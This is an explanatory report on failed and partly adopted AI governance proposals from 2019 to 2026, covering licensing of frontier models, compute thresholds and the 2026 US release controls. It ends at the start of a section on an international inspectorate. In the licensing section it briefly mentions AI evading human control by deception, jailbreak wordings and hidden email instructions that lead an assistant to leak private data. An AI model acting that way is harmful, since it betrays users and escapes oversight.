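# Think-tank AI governance proposals that failed to win adoption, 2019 to 2026

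## Who proposed rules for advanced AI, and what counts as failure

AI governance means deciding, through laws, treaties, standards and company policies, how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Governments make most of the binding decisions, but many of the ideas they consider come from think tanks, which are research institutes that write for policymakers, and from nonprofits that work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Between 2019 and 2026, these organisations proposed licences for the most capable models, an international agency with inspectors, pauses in training triggered by signs of danger, treaty limits on computing power, strict liability for catastrophes and international bans on particular uses. By early December 2026, several of the best-known proposals had not taken effect in the form their proponents wanted.

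It can be hard to say whether a proposal failed, because the answer depends on what counts as adoption. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report on them to the federal government, and fifteen months later President Trump revoked the order. That could count as a success, a failure or something in between.

### Frontier models and training compute

Almost all the proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. Developers build such a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast body of writing. Training on this one task gives the model many abilities, including translating, summarising and writing computer code.

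The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the early case for regulating frontier models. It defined them as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition excludes a narrow system that designs toxic molecules, however dangerous it is, and they would have left such systems to more targeted law.

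Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers can miss them. Developers have trouble preventing misuse once a model is in wide use. Models also spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. But Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of frontier models was too imprecise to write into a regulation.

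Lawmakers therefore chose a measure they could use, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but no one can predict the resulting abilities even roughly. Compute is only a rough proxy for ability, since better data or algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute.

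People often confuse this count with computing speed, which is operations per second. The glossary note in *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise useful comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contains this mistake. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used both quantities. Its reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

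### The proposers and their money

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND are research institutes. RAND has worked on US national security for 75 years and manages four research centres for the federal government. All four institutes write papers, answer government consultations and testify. When the White House asked for views on national AI priorities, CNAS's *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence” Request for Information* (2023) concentrated on frontier models. The three witnesses listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), on threats from advanced technology, came from CSIS, RAND and CSET.

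Evaluation nonprofits test models for dangerous abilities. METR, the best known, helped develop the idea that a company should commit to stop if its tests reveal a specified danger.

Campaign groups ask for more. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That May, the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical research and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Future Society works on European and international rules, including red lines.

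These organisations' aims conflict. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, addressed the Senate in 2023 on how AI could strengthen American national security instead of weakening it, and his recommendations included export controls on advanced chips. His agenda assumes that the United States will keep building frontier models and should stay ahead, while MIRI holds that nobody should build the next ones.

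Critics often attack the institutes over their funding. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost its whole budget. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In a hostile letter to Matheny, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) said the foundation gave RAND $16 million in 2023 and pointed to Matheny's place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Critics argue that the rules such institutes propose serve established companies and keep newcomers out.

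The connections are real, but it is less clear what they prove about motive. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET to the Biden White House, told the paper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The funding does explain capacity, because it paid for staff who could draft detailed policy when officials wanted it.

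People can also move between the think tanks that propose rules and the government that could adopt them. Matheny was CSET's founding director, served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND.

Companies also helped develop the proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 listed authors. Some worked at GovAI, CNAS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and two at a law firm. A note on the first page states that listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, and that their employers do not necessarily endorse any. OpenAI publicly favoured licensing that year, according to CSIS. Very few proposals came from a single organisation, so a "think-tank proposal" can only mean one that think tanks developed or championed.

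### Who can adopt a proposal

Legislatures can adopt a proposal by passing a statute. Statutes are slow to pass and hard to undo. The European Union took this route with its AI Act in 2024, and several American states have done so since. Congress has not passed a comparable law on frontier models.

Executive branches can move faster, by issuing orders or by writing regulations under powers that a legislature granted earlier, sometimes for another purpose. But the next president can cancel an order with a signature.

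International bodies can conclude treaties, which bind the states that join them. More often they issue declarations, which bind nobody.

Developers can adopt a proposal themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories and rates the text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. A company policy counts as adoption only if it binds the company to do what the proposal required. A statement of intent does not count, and a company can later drop even a binding policy.

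### From principles to proposals, and the swings since

In 2019, AI governance typically produced statements of principle. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted one that May which called for AI systems to be transparent, robust and accountable. It carried no penalties, and governments could sign it without changing what they did.

The proposals that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were far more specific than earlier ones. Matheny asked senators for mandatory reporting in April 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, and the Senate heard its three think-tank witnesses in September. Biden signed his order on 30 October, and two days later governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The EU's statute and the Seoul commitments followed in 2024. That year, in an early sign of resistance, California's governor vetoed SB 1047,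 the most demanding of the state bills.

Federal AI policy changed in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office and three days later signed his own, with the stated aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Names changed too. The Paris summit that February was called an "Action" summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025, Trump signed another order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

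California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025, and New York followed in December. In CSIS's reading, the state bills that became law were modest and matched what companies already did, while the most demanding versions failed.

Anthropic's Mythos model revived demand in Washington for control of advanced AI in 2026. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic restricted its release in April. Within weeks the White House was considering government review of models before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump against signing an order. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary framework that stopped short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research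 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Six outcomes

A proposal's *core requirement* is the part that the argument for the proposal can't work without. In a licensing scheme, for example, it is the authority's power to refuse a licence, because without that power the scheme is only a register. The possible outcomes as of early December 2026 are listed below.

| Outcome | What must have happened |
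|---|---|
| Adopted | A government, international body or developer put the core requirement into force, by law, order, treaty or binding company policy, and it is still in force. |
| Diluted | The proposal took effect after losing the part that was meant to constrain behaviour, such as a power to refuse, stop or punish. |
| Adopted then reversed | The core requirement was in force for a time, and then a body with the authority to remove it did so. |
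| Rejected | A body with the power to adopt the proposal decided against it before it took effect, and no other body has adopted it since. |
| Abandoned by its advocates | The organisations that championed the proposal stopped asking for it, without any such decision. |
| Still pending | The proposal has active advocates, and no body with the power to adopt it has decided either way. |

These outcomes apply to ideas, which can survive the failure of individual bills. It makes sense to credit each idea with the furthest point any version of it has reached, and to record where, because otherwise every idea with persistent sponsors would look like a series of failures. For example, the first version of New York's bill required developers to bring in outside evaluators to examine their models, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to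 their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Judged by those two bills alone, the requirement would count as rejected, but CSIS found it, as a binding obligation, in an Illinois bill that had recently won approval by mid-2026.

Whether a proposal was adopted also doesn't measure its merit. Legislators reject sound proposals because an election intervenes or an industry objects, and they pass weak ones because nobody opposes them. Some rejections, though, rest on arguments that deserve an answer. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) objected to pre-release review because government checkpoints grow. In 2022, China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. By Loesel's account, regulators there later withheld approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel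 argued that an American government could extract concessions in the same way if it stood between a company and its revenue. If that argument is right, proposals for pre-release review deserved to lose, but their defeat doesn't show whether it is right.

### The reporting duty of 2023 as a test case

Biden's reporting duty is a good test of these definitions because its history is unusually well documented. Six months before the order, Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act, a statute for keeping industry ready to supply national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His suggested thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations and 100 billion parameters. (A bit operation is a smaller unit than the floating-point operation that the order later used, so the two compute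 figures do not compare directly.)

In September, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott gave the Senate a longer list of recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). It included a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times larger than any AI system to date. The executive order issued 41 days later used the same statute and the same number, so its general threshold would apply only to the next generation of models.

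Republicans credited RAND with even more influence in their letter to Matheny, claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order's reporting section does not support that claim. Alstott wanted developers of frontier models to maintain adequate security, but the order required them to *report* their security measures. He wanted cloud providers to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation, but the order told the Commerce Department to propose such checks for foreign customers. Most important, he wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, that could lead to a model being held back if it did not pass. The order required companies to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, but that section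 gave officials no power to hold a model back. The same donor funded both the RAND advice that the White House took and the advice it rejected, which is some reason to doubt that funding alone determined what was adopted.

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on that quarter's activities and those planned for the following six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to keep reporting until it had filed seven reports with nothing new in them. Comments closed on 11 October. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* confirms that the bureau had issued no final rule by the time Trump revoked the order.

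On a lenient rule, a requirement is in force once a legal instrument obliges someone to comply and the government has used it. The reporting duty meets this test because the order required the Commerce Department to apply the interim thresholds until it wrote better ones, and companies had to answer a compulsory survey. At the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the duty as in effect until the day of the revocation, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, listed it among the things that stopped that day. Under this rule, the outcome is *adopted then reversed*.

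A strict test would count a requirement as in force only when a final regulation applies it continuously to everyone it is meant to cover. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the government obtained only one round of answers from companies it had selected, and the quarterly reporting requirement never went beyond a draft. By this test, the duty had not yet been adopted when a new president stopped it, so the outcome is *rejected*. Labels in reference works do not resolve the question. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the public policy database AGORA, lists the order as "proposed and/or enacted" and "now defunct", which fits both readings.

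The lenient rule is better here, provided the record also states that only a single survey was in force, for just under a year. The strict rule stops advocates from counting announcements as victories, but it requires more than adoption ordinarily means and would exclude a legal obligation that companies had to meet.

Whether a proposal failed depends as much on which proposal is being judged as on the rule for judging failure. In April, Matheny proposed a reporting duty as one item on a longer list. The order included the core of that duty, and Trump later reversed it. Alstott's plan called for independent assessment with the power to hold a model back. The order diluted that plan from the start because it left out this power.

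The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the whole of Biden's order, so its repeal does not settle whether it was a good idea. The order placed some 150 requirements on more than 50 federal bodies, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal all of it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it in a list of 78 items that also included orders on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and sanctions in the West Bank. The companies' answers were confidential by law, so outsiders cannot judge what officials learned from them. Sixteen months after the repeal, the same administration began to consider reviewing models before release. Loesel, who opposed both measures, thought the new plan looked remarkably similar to the old one and arguably more intrusive.

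## Licences for frontier models

Licensing means that a developer may not train or release a model until a public authority has approved it. Governments already license aircraft, medicines, banks and power stations, and Alstott drew on the same tradition when he asked the Senate in 2023 for an assessment that could hold a model back. Politicians and journalists also use the word for weaker rules, which are easiest to distinguish from licensing because they let a developer proceed if officials do nothing.

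| Rule | What the developer must do | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that the company or model exists | The model comes out |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model, or let officials test it, and hand over the results | The model comes out once the tests are over, whatever they found |
| Audit | Let an outsider check whether the company follows the rules | The model comes out |
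| Emergency power to stop a model | Nothing, until an official orders a halt | The model comes out and stays out |
| Licence | Apply, and show that the model meets a standard | The model stays unreleased |

Under a licence, the developer bears the cost of official delay. Under the other rules, a slow or understaffed regulator lets the model through.

### The argument for approval before release

Anderljung and colleagues based the best-known case for licensing on their three reasons for treating frontier models separately. One is that dangerous abilities arrive unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, have appeared quite suddenly. More abilities emerge after release. Users discovered that a model solves problems better when they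 tell it to reason step by step, and customers can retrain a model on their own data or connect it to a search engine. A developer therefore can't list at release everything a model will be able to do.

Another premise is that safeguards on a released model are unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out private data. The request alone often doesn't show whether a use is good or bad, since a company and a propagandist can both ask for help writing a newsletter.

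A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw copies of the weights once other people hold them. People often restate the premise too broadly, as the claim that developers can't recall a released model.

The remaining premise is that capabilities spread, which makes a model hard to recall. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also reproduce a model without copying it. Google DeepMind had built a stronger language model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and outside researchers matched AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in about two years. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so far more people can misuse such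 a model than can make one. Thieves could also steal the weights before any release.

If all three premises hold, fining a developer after the harm is too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore discussed a licence to deploy a model widely, similar to the approval a drug needs before sale. They thought a licence to develop one might also be necessary, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and dangerous pathogens, whose American holders must register, assess their security and accept inspections. A developer might have to show, before it began training, that it could protect the weights.

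The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" recommended licensing only for the highest-risk AI, and only where other rules looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and it wanted governments to develop safety standards, tests and expert staff first. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was less cautious. In Senate testimony quoted in the paper, he said, "I think we need a licensing regime", and he wanted models above a certain size and capability kept from free distribution.

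The three premises show that somebody should examine a model before release, but mandatory testing would achieve that, so they do not quite justify a licence. The case for a licence also depends on the belief that an official will judge the results better than the developer, or at least with better incentives. Much of the opposition to licensing stems from disagreement with that belief.

### Objections to the premises

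Researchers still dispute how sudden the jumps in ability are, because some of the suddenness may come from how they score the tests. A more serious objection to licensing is that if nobody can test a model exhaustively, a government examiner can't either, so a licence may give false assurance. The white paper quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do. Ho, a critic whose argument the law professor Farahany summarised, would have officials track real harms as they occur, as drug regulators do with side effects, instead of guessing at theoretical ones.

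Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to reassess released models regularly, perhaps every three months, and to keep the ability to withdraw them quickly. Incident reporting works well for small, frequent harms, because regulators can learn from the early cases, but badly for a catastrophe that happens once. The choice between licensing and incident reporting therefore depends heavily on which kind of harm a person expects.

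When a model stays on a company's servers, the company can watch for abuse and cut it off, which answers the worry about safeguards. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that firms which provide access to models are often best placed to do this. Anthropic showed that withdrawal is possible when it pulled two models from the market in June 2026, but customers lost a product they were already using. Refusing a licence before launch would have spared them that loss, a practical argument for licensing that the 2023 debate largely missed.

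If capabilities spread within months, a national licence can only delay their spread, especially when some of the rivals are abroad. Anderljung and colleagues thought a delay was worthwhile. Security researchers already keep a newly found software flaw secret until the manufacturer can repair it, and delaying the spread of a dangerous model could likewise give defenders time to prepare. But defenders also need good models, and Truth on the Market opposed restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because such models help defensive tools to spread.

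Open models are the hardest case for licensing. They make AI cheaper and let academics study large models directly, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged, but they are also the models for which approval before release matters most. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, noted that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and concluded that controls can then work only at particular chokepoints. An authority trying to avoid irreversible mistakes would refuse open releases first, so the burden would fall on the part of the industry least able to lobby against it.

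### Objections to the regulator

Small companies often can't afford the lawyers, testers and months of waiting that large ones can. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed firms, and that a regulator dependent on industry for its expertise might come to serve the industry. They suggested subsidising smaller developers, using independent experts and making officials wait before taking industry jobs. Ho also raised the question of motive, since rules against open weights might suit companies such as OpenAI, which had sold access to closed models for years. OpenAI's support for licensing could reflect self-interest, sincere concern or both, but a rule can protect incumbents whatever its sponsors intended.

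Licensing also depends on the regulator's knowledge, because an authority needs a standard before it can decide who meets it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen judged that the hardest part of the June 2026 order to carry out would be deciding which models to cover. Review also creates a new target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems would hold a concentration of sensitive details about models and cyber threats. Supporters can answer that officials have already gained experience, though without a licensing law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models voluntarily since 2024. The institute, like Loesel, feared that an administration would turn an approval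 power into a political tool.

American law adds an obstacle that most other countries don't have. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. A licensing rule forbids an activity until the government approves it, so it would be much harder to defend in court if judges treat models as speech.

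Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the amendment protects a model's outputs for two reasons. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and AI companies make expressive choices, as an editor does, when they select training data and set guardrails. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, went further and treated language models themselves as "pure speech". On that view, a restriction must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn.

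Rozenshtein (2024) replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* made a similar point about outputs, arguing that it is hard to say which human is speaking when a chatbot gives an opinion about the Beatles that neither its user nor anyone at its developer shares. The essay acknowledged that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

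Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, offered the most practical answer. Because nobody knows how courts will rule, Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, still saw only a narrow path for federal rules on open models. The speech objection is therefore a strong reason to put the standards, deadlines and appeals in a statute, though it doesn't rule out licensing altogether.

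### From licensing to testing in Congress, 2023 to 2025

Licensing had an unusually prominent backer at first. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licences. The idea also seemed popular. Anderljung and colleagues cited an April 2023 survey in which 70 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, compared with 52 per cent in a different poll in January 2022.

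That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. According to Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would guard against regulatory capture.

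The two senators proposed licensing a much wider range of AI systems than the white paper had. Their examples included GPT-4, which had already been on sale for six months, and facial recognition, which they classed as a high-risk use. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted to exempt existing models and leave narrow systems to other laws. The wider scope covered civil-rights concerns and could attract allies, but it also gave more companies a reason to object. The framework was a one-page list of principles, and Congress never turned it into a licensing law.

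Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers of the most advanced systems from deploying them without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill gave up the central feature of a licence. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the tests, but it did not require them to pass. This change answers some of the objections about ignorant or politicised officials, because the department would have less to decide, but it leaves open what should happen when a test finds something alarming. A year later the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

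### The summer of 2026, step by step

While Congress waited, the Trump administration acquired something close to the power Altman had asked for, without a licensing statute and after formally denying that it wanted one.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an order on advanced AI in late May and then abruptly postponed it. The main changes were to the section on access to models. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

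Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It required agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. The order did not set a waiting period before a public release.

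The order also stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Most readers at the time took the disclaimer at face value. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described a victory for officials who wanted AI to develop faster. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gave a more perceptive account of what could follow. It noted that the order rejected an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, but that its classified test supplied the measuring tool a mandatory scheme would need.

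Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The controls had a much wider effect because Anthropic pulled both models from the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that officials apparently acted because Amazon had warned that someone could get around the model's safeguards. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, since officials had acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

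The legal basis was also weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examined the theory that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the department's export bureau had said that potential access alone is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have provided a firmer legal basis by adding model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

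Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then the government had also intervened in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, which the company released on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

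Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's delay as a sign that the administration was applying a policy to the whole industry. Over the previous fortnight, it had been unclear whether the June controls were a punishment for Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting in court over a Defense Department contract dispute.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but did not publish it. In September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about the framework. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release any, according to The Information.

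### Whether the government adopted licensing

Several observers concluded that licensing had arrived in practice. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to a licensing regime but that all of them together did. After the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, any later "request" carried a threat. The Foundation for American Innovation, an institute on the right, had reached a similar conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It complained that nobody knew the requirements for approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it.

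In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, Adam Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence. The agreement between that think tank and the Foundation for American Innovation is better evidence because the two organisations have little in common politically.

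These writers are right about the effect, but adoption also requires a binding rule that contains the proposal's core requirement. The 12 June controls bound Anthropic, but they removed models already on sale, so they fit the category of an emergency power to stop a model in the table above. OpenAI's case looks much more like a licence because the company waited for approval before its broad launch, but it did so only in response to a request. No public legal text requires developers to apply for approval, and Just Security, another legal publication, argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme that lacked a statutory basis.

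Licensing as its advocates proposed it is *still pending*, because Congress could create a general licensing duty but has not decided whether to. The disclaimer in the June order does not amount to a rejection, since the president could not have created that duty alone. The government has not adopted the proposal, but it has obtained much of the proposal's result through an informal system, which lasts only as long as companies expect trouble if they ignore it. "Diluted" would be the wrong label, because the power to constrain developers survived without the published standards, expert testing and routes of appeal that were meant to limit it.

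The informal system confirms the old fear that officials might hold this power before they have a standard to apply. The Center for American Progress pointed out that, under secret rules, an administration could name one political party a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and leave out the other. The system also weakens the claim that refusing to legislate keeps the state out of releases, since Washington controlled releases in June 2026 without a licensing law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggested that officials could keep the test questions classified but publish the threshold of compute or capability that triggers a review, so that developers would at least know whether the review applied to them.

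### The bills that would make the power lawful

Most of the statutory proposals of 2026 would have let developers release a model without a licence unless officials acted to stop the release.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked Congress for legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would publish test results and regular risk reports, secure their model weights and hire at least one independent evaluator to review their work. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic wanted states to keep their own laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

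The thresholds are meant to address the objection about small competitors. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order, but only at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up would be exempt however large its model, which invites the opposite criticism that a dangerous model from a small company would escape the rules. The plan remained a company's proposal, and in November Amodei extended the request to risky training runs.

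The Center for American Progress also accepted that a president might need to stop a dangerous model, and thought another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. It wanted Congress to make the power temporary and to add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It considered the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, both introduced by August, early attempts to address some of these problems. Neither had become law by early December.

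The proposal with the most powerful sponsors was a Senate draft negotiated by Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) relayed its terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

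The right to go to court would provide one of the protections missing since June. Much else was undecided, including the scope of the blocking power and who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill stalled within weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation, although his officials had been deciding which models could be released. By 29 September the talks had reached a standstill,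 according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

That same week, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft had not become law by early December either, so the unpublished August framework remained the closest thing the United States had to a federal rule on releasing frontier models.

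## An international AI agency with powers of inspection

A licence issued in the United States has no force in China or France. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing, and he and two other OpenAI leaders called for an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects anywhere. They modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff inspect nuclear plants, and commentators soon shortened the idea to an "IAEA for AI". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported a similar agency that year. By early December 2026, governments had created several new bodies to discuss AI, but none had inspectors.

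### What an inspectorate does

An IAEA-style agency has three functions. It collects declarations from governments or companies about their facilities, which for AI would be the large data centres where developers train and run frontier models. It inspects those facilities to check that the declarations are true and that the operators follow agreed rules. It refers any violations to a body that can impose penalties. Inspection is the core requirement, because without it the agency would have to take every declaration on trust.

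People also use the IAEA's name for bodies that would not carry out inspections. A scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), reviews published research and reports what experts know. A standards body writes rules and leaves others to apply them. A joint laboratory, usually modelled on the European particle physics centre CERN, does research itself. In a forum for talks, governments compare views and perhaps sign a declaration. Any of these bodies would be unlikely to catch a country that secretly broke an agreement on AI.

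The best-known plan for a joint laboratory would also need inspectors. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, suggested confining research on superintelligence to one highly secure international site. Wasil (2024) pointed out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that someone would then have to detect unauthorised projects everywhere else.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA opened in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civil material to make them.

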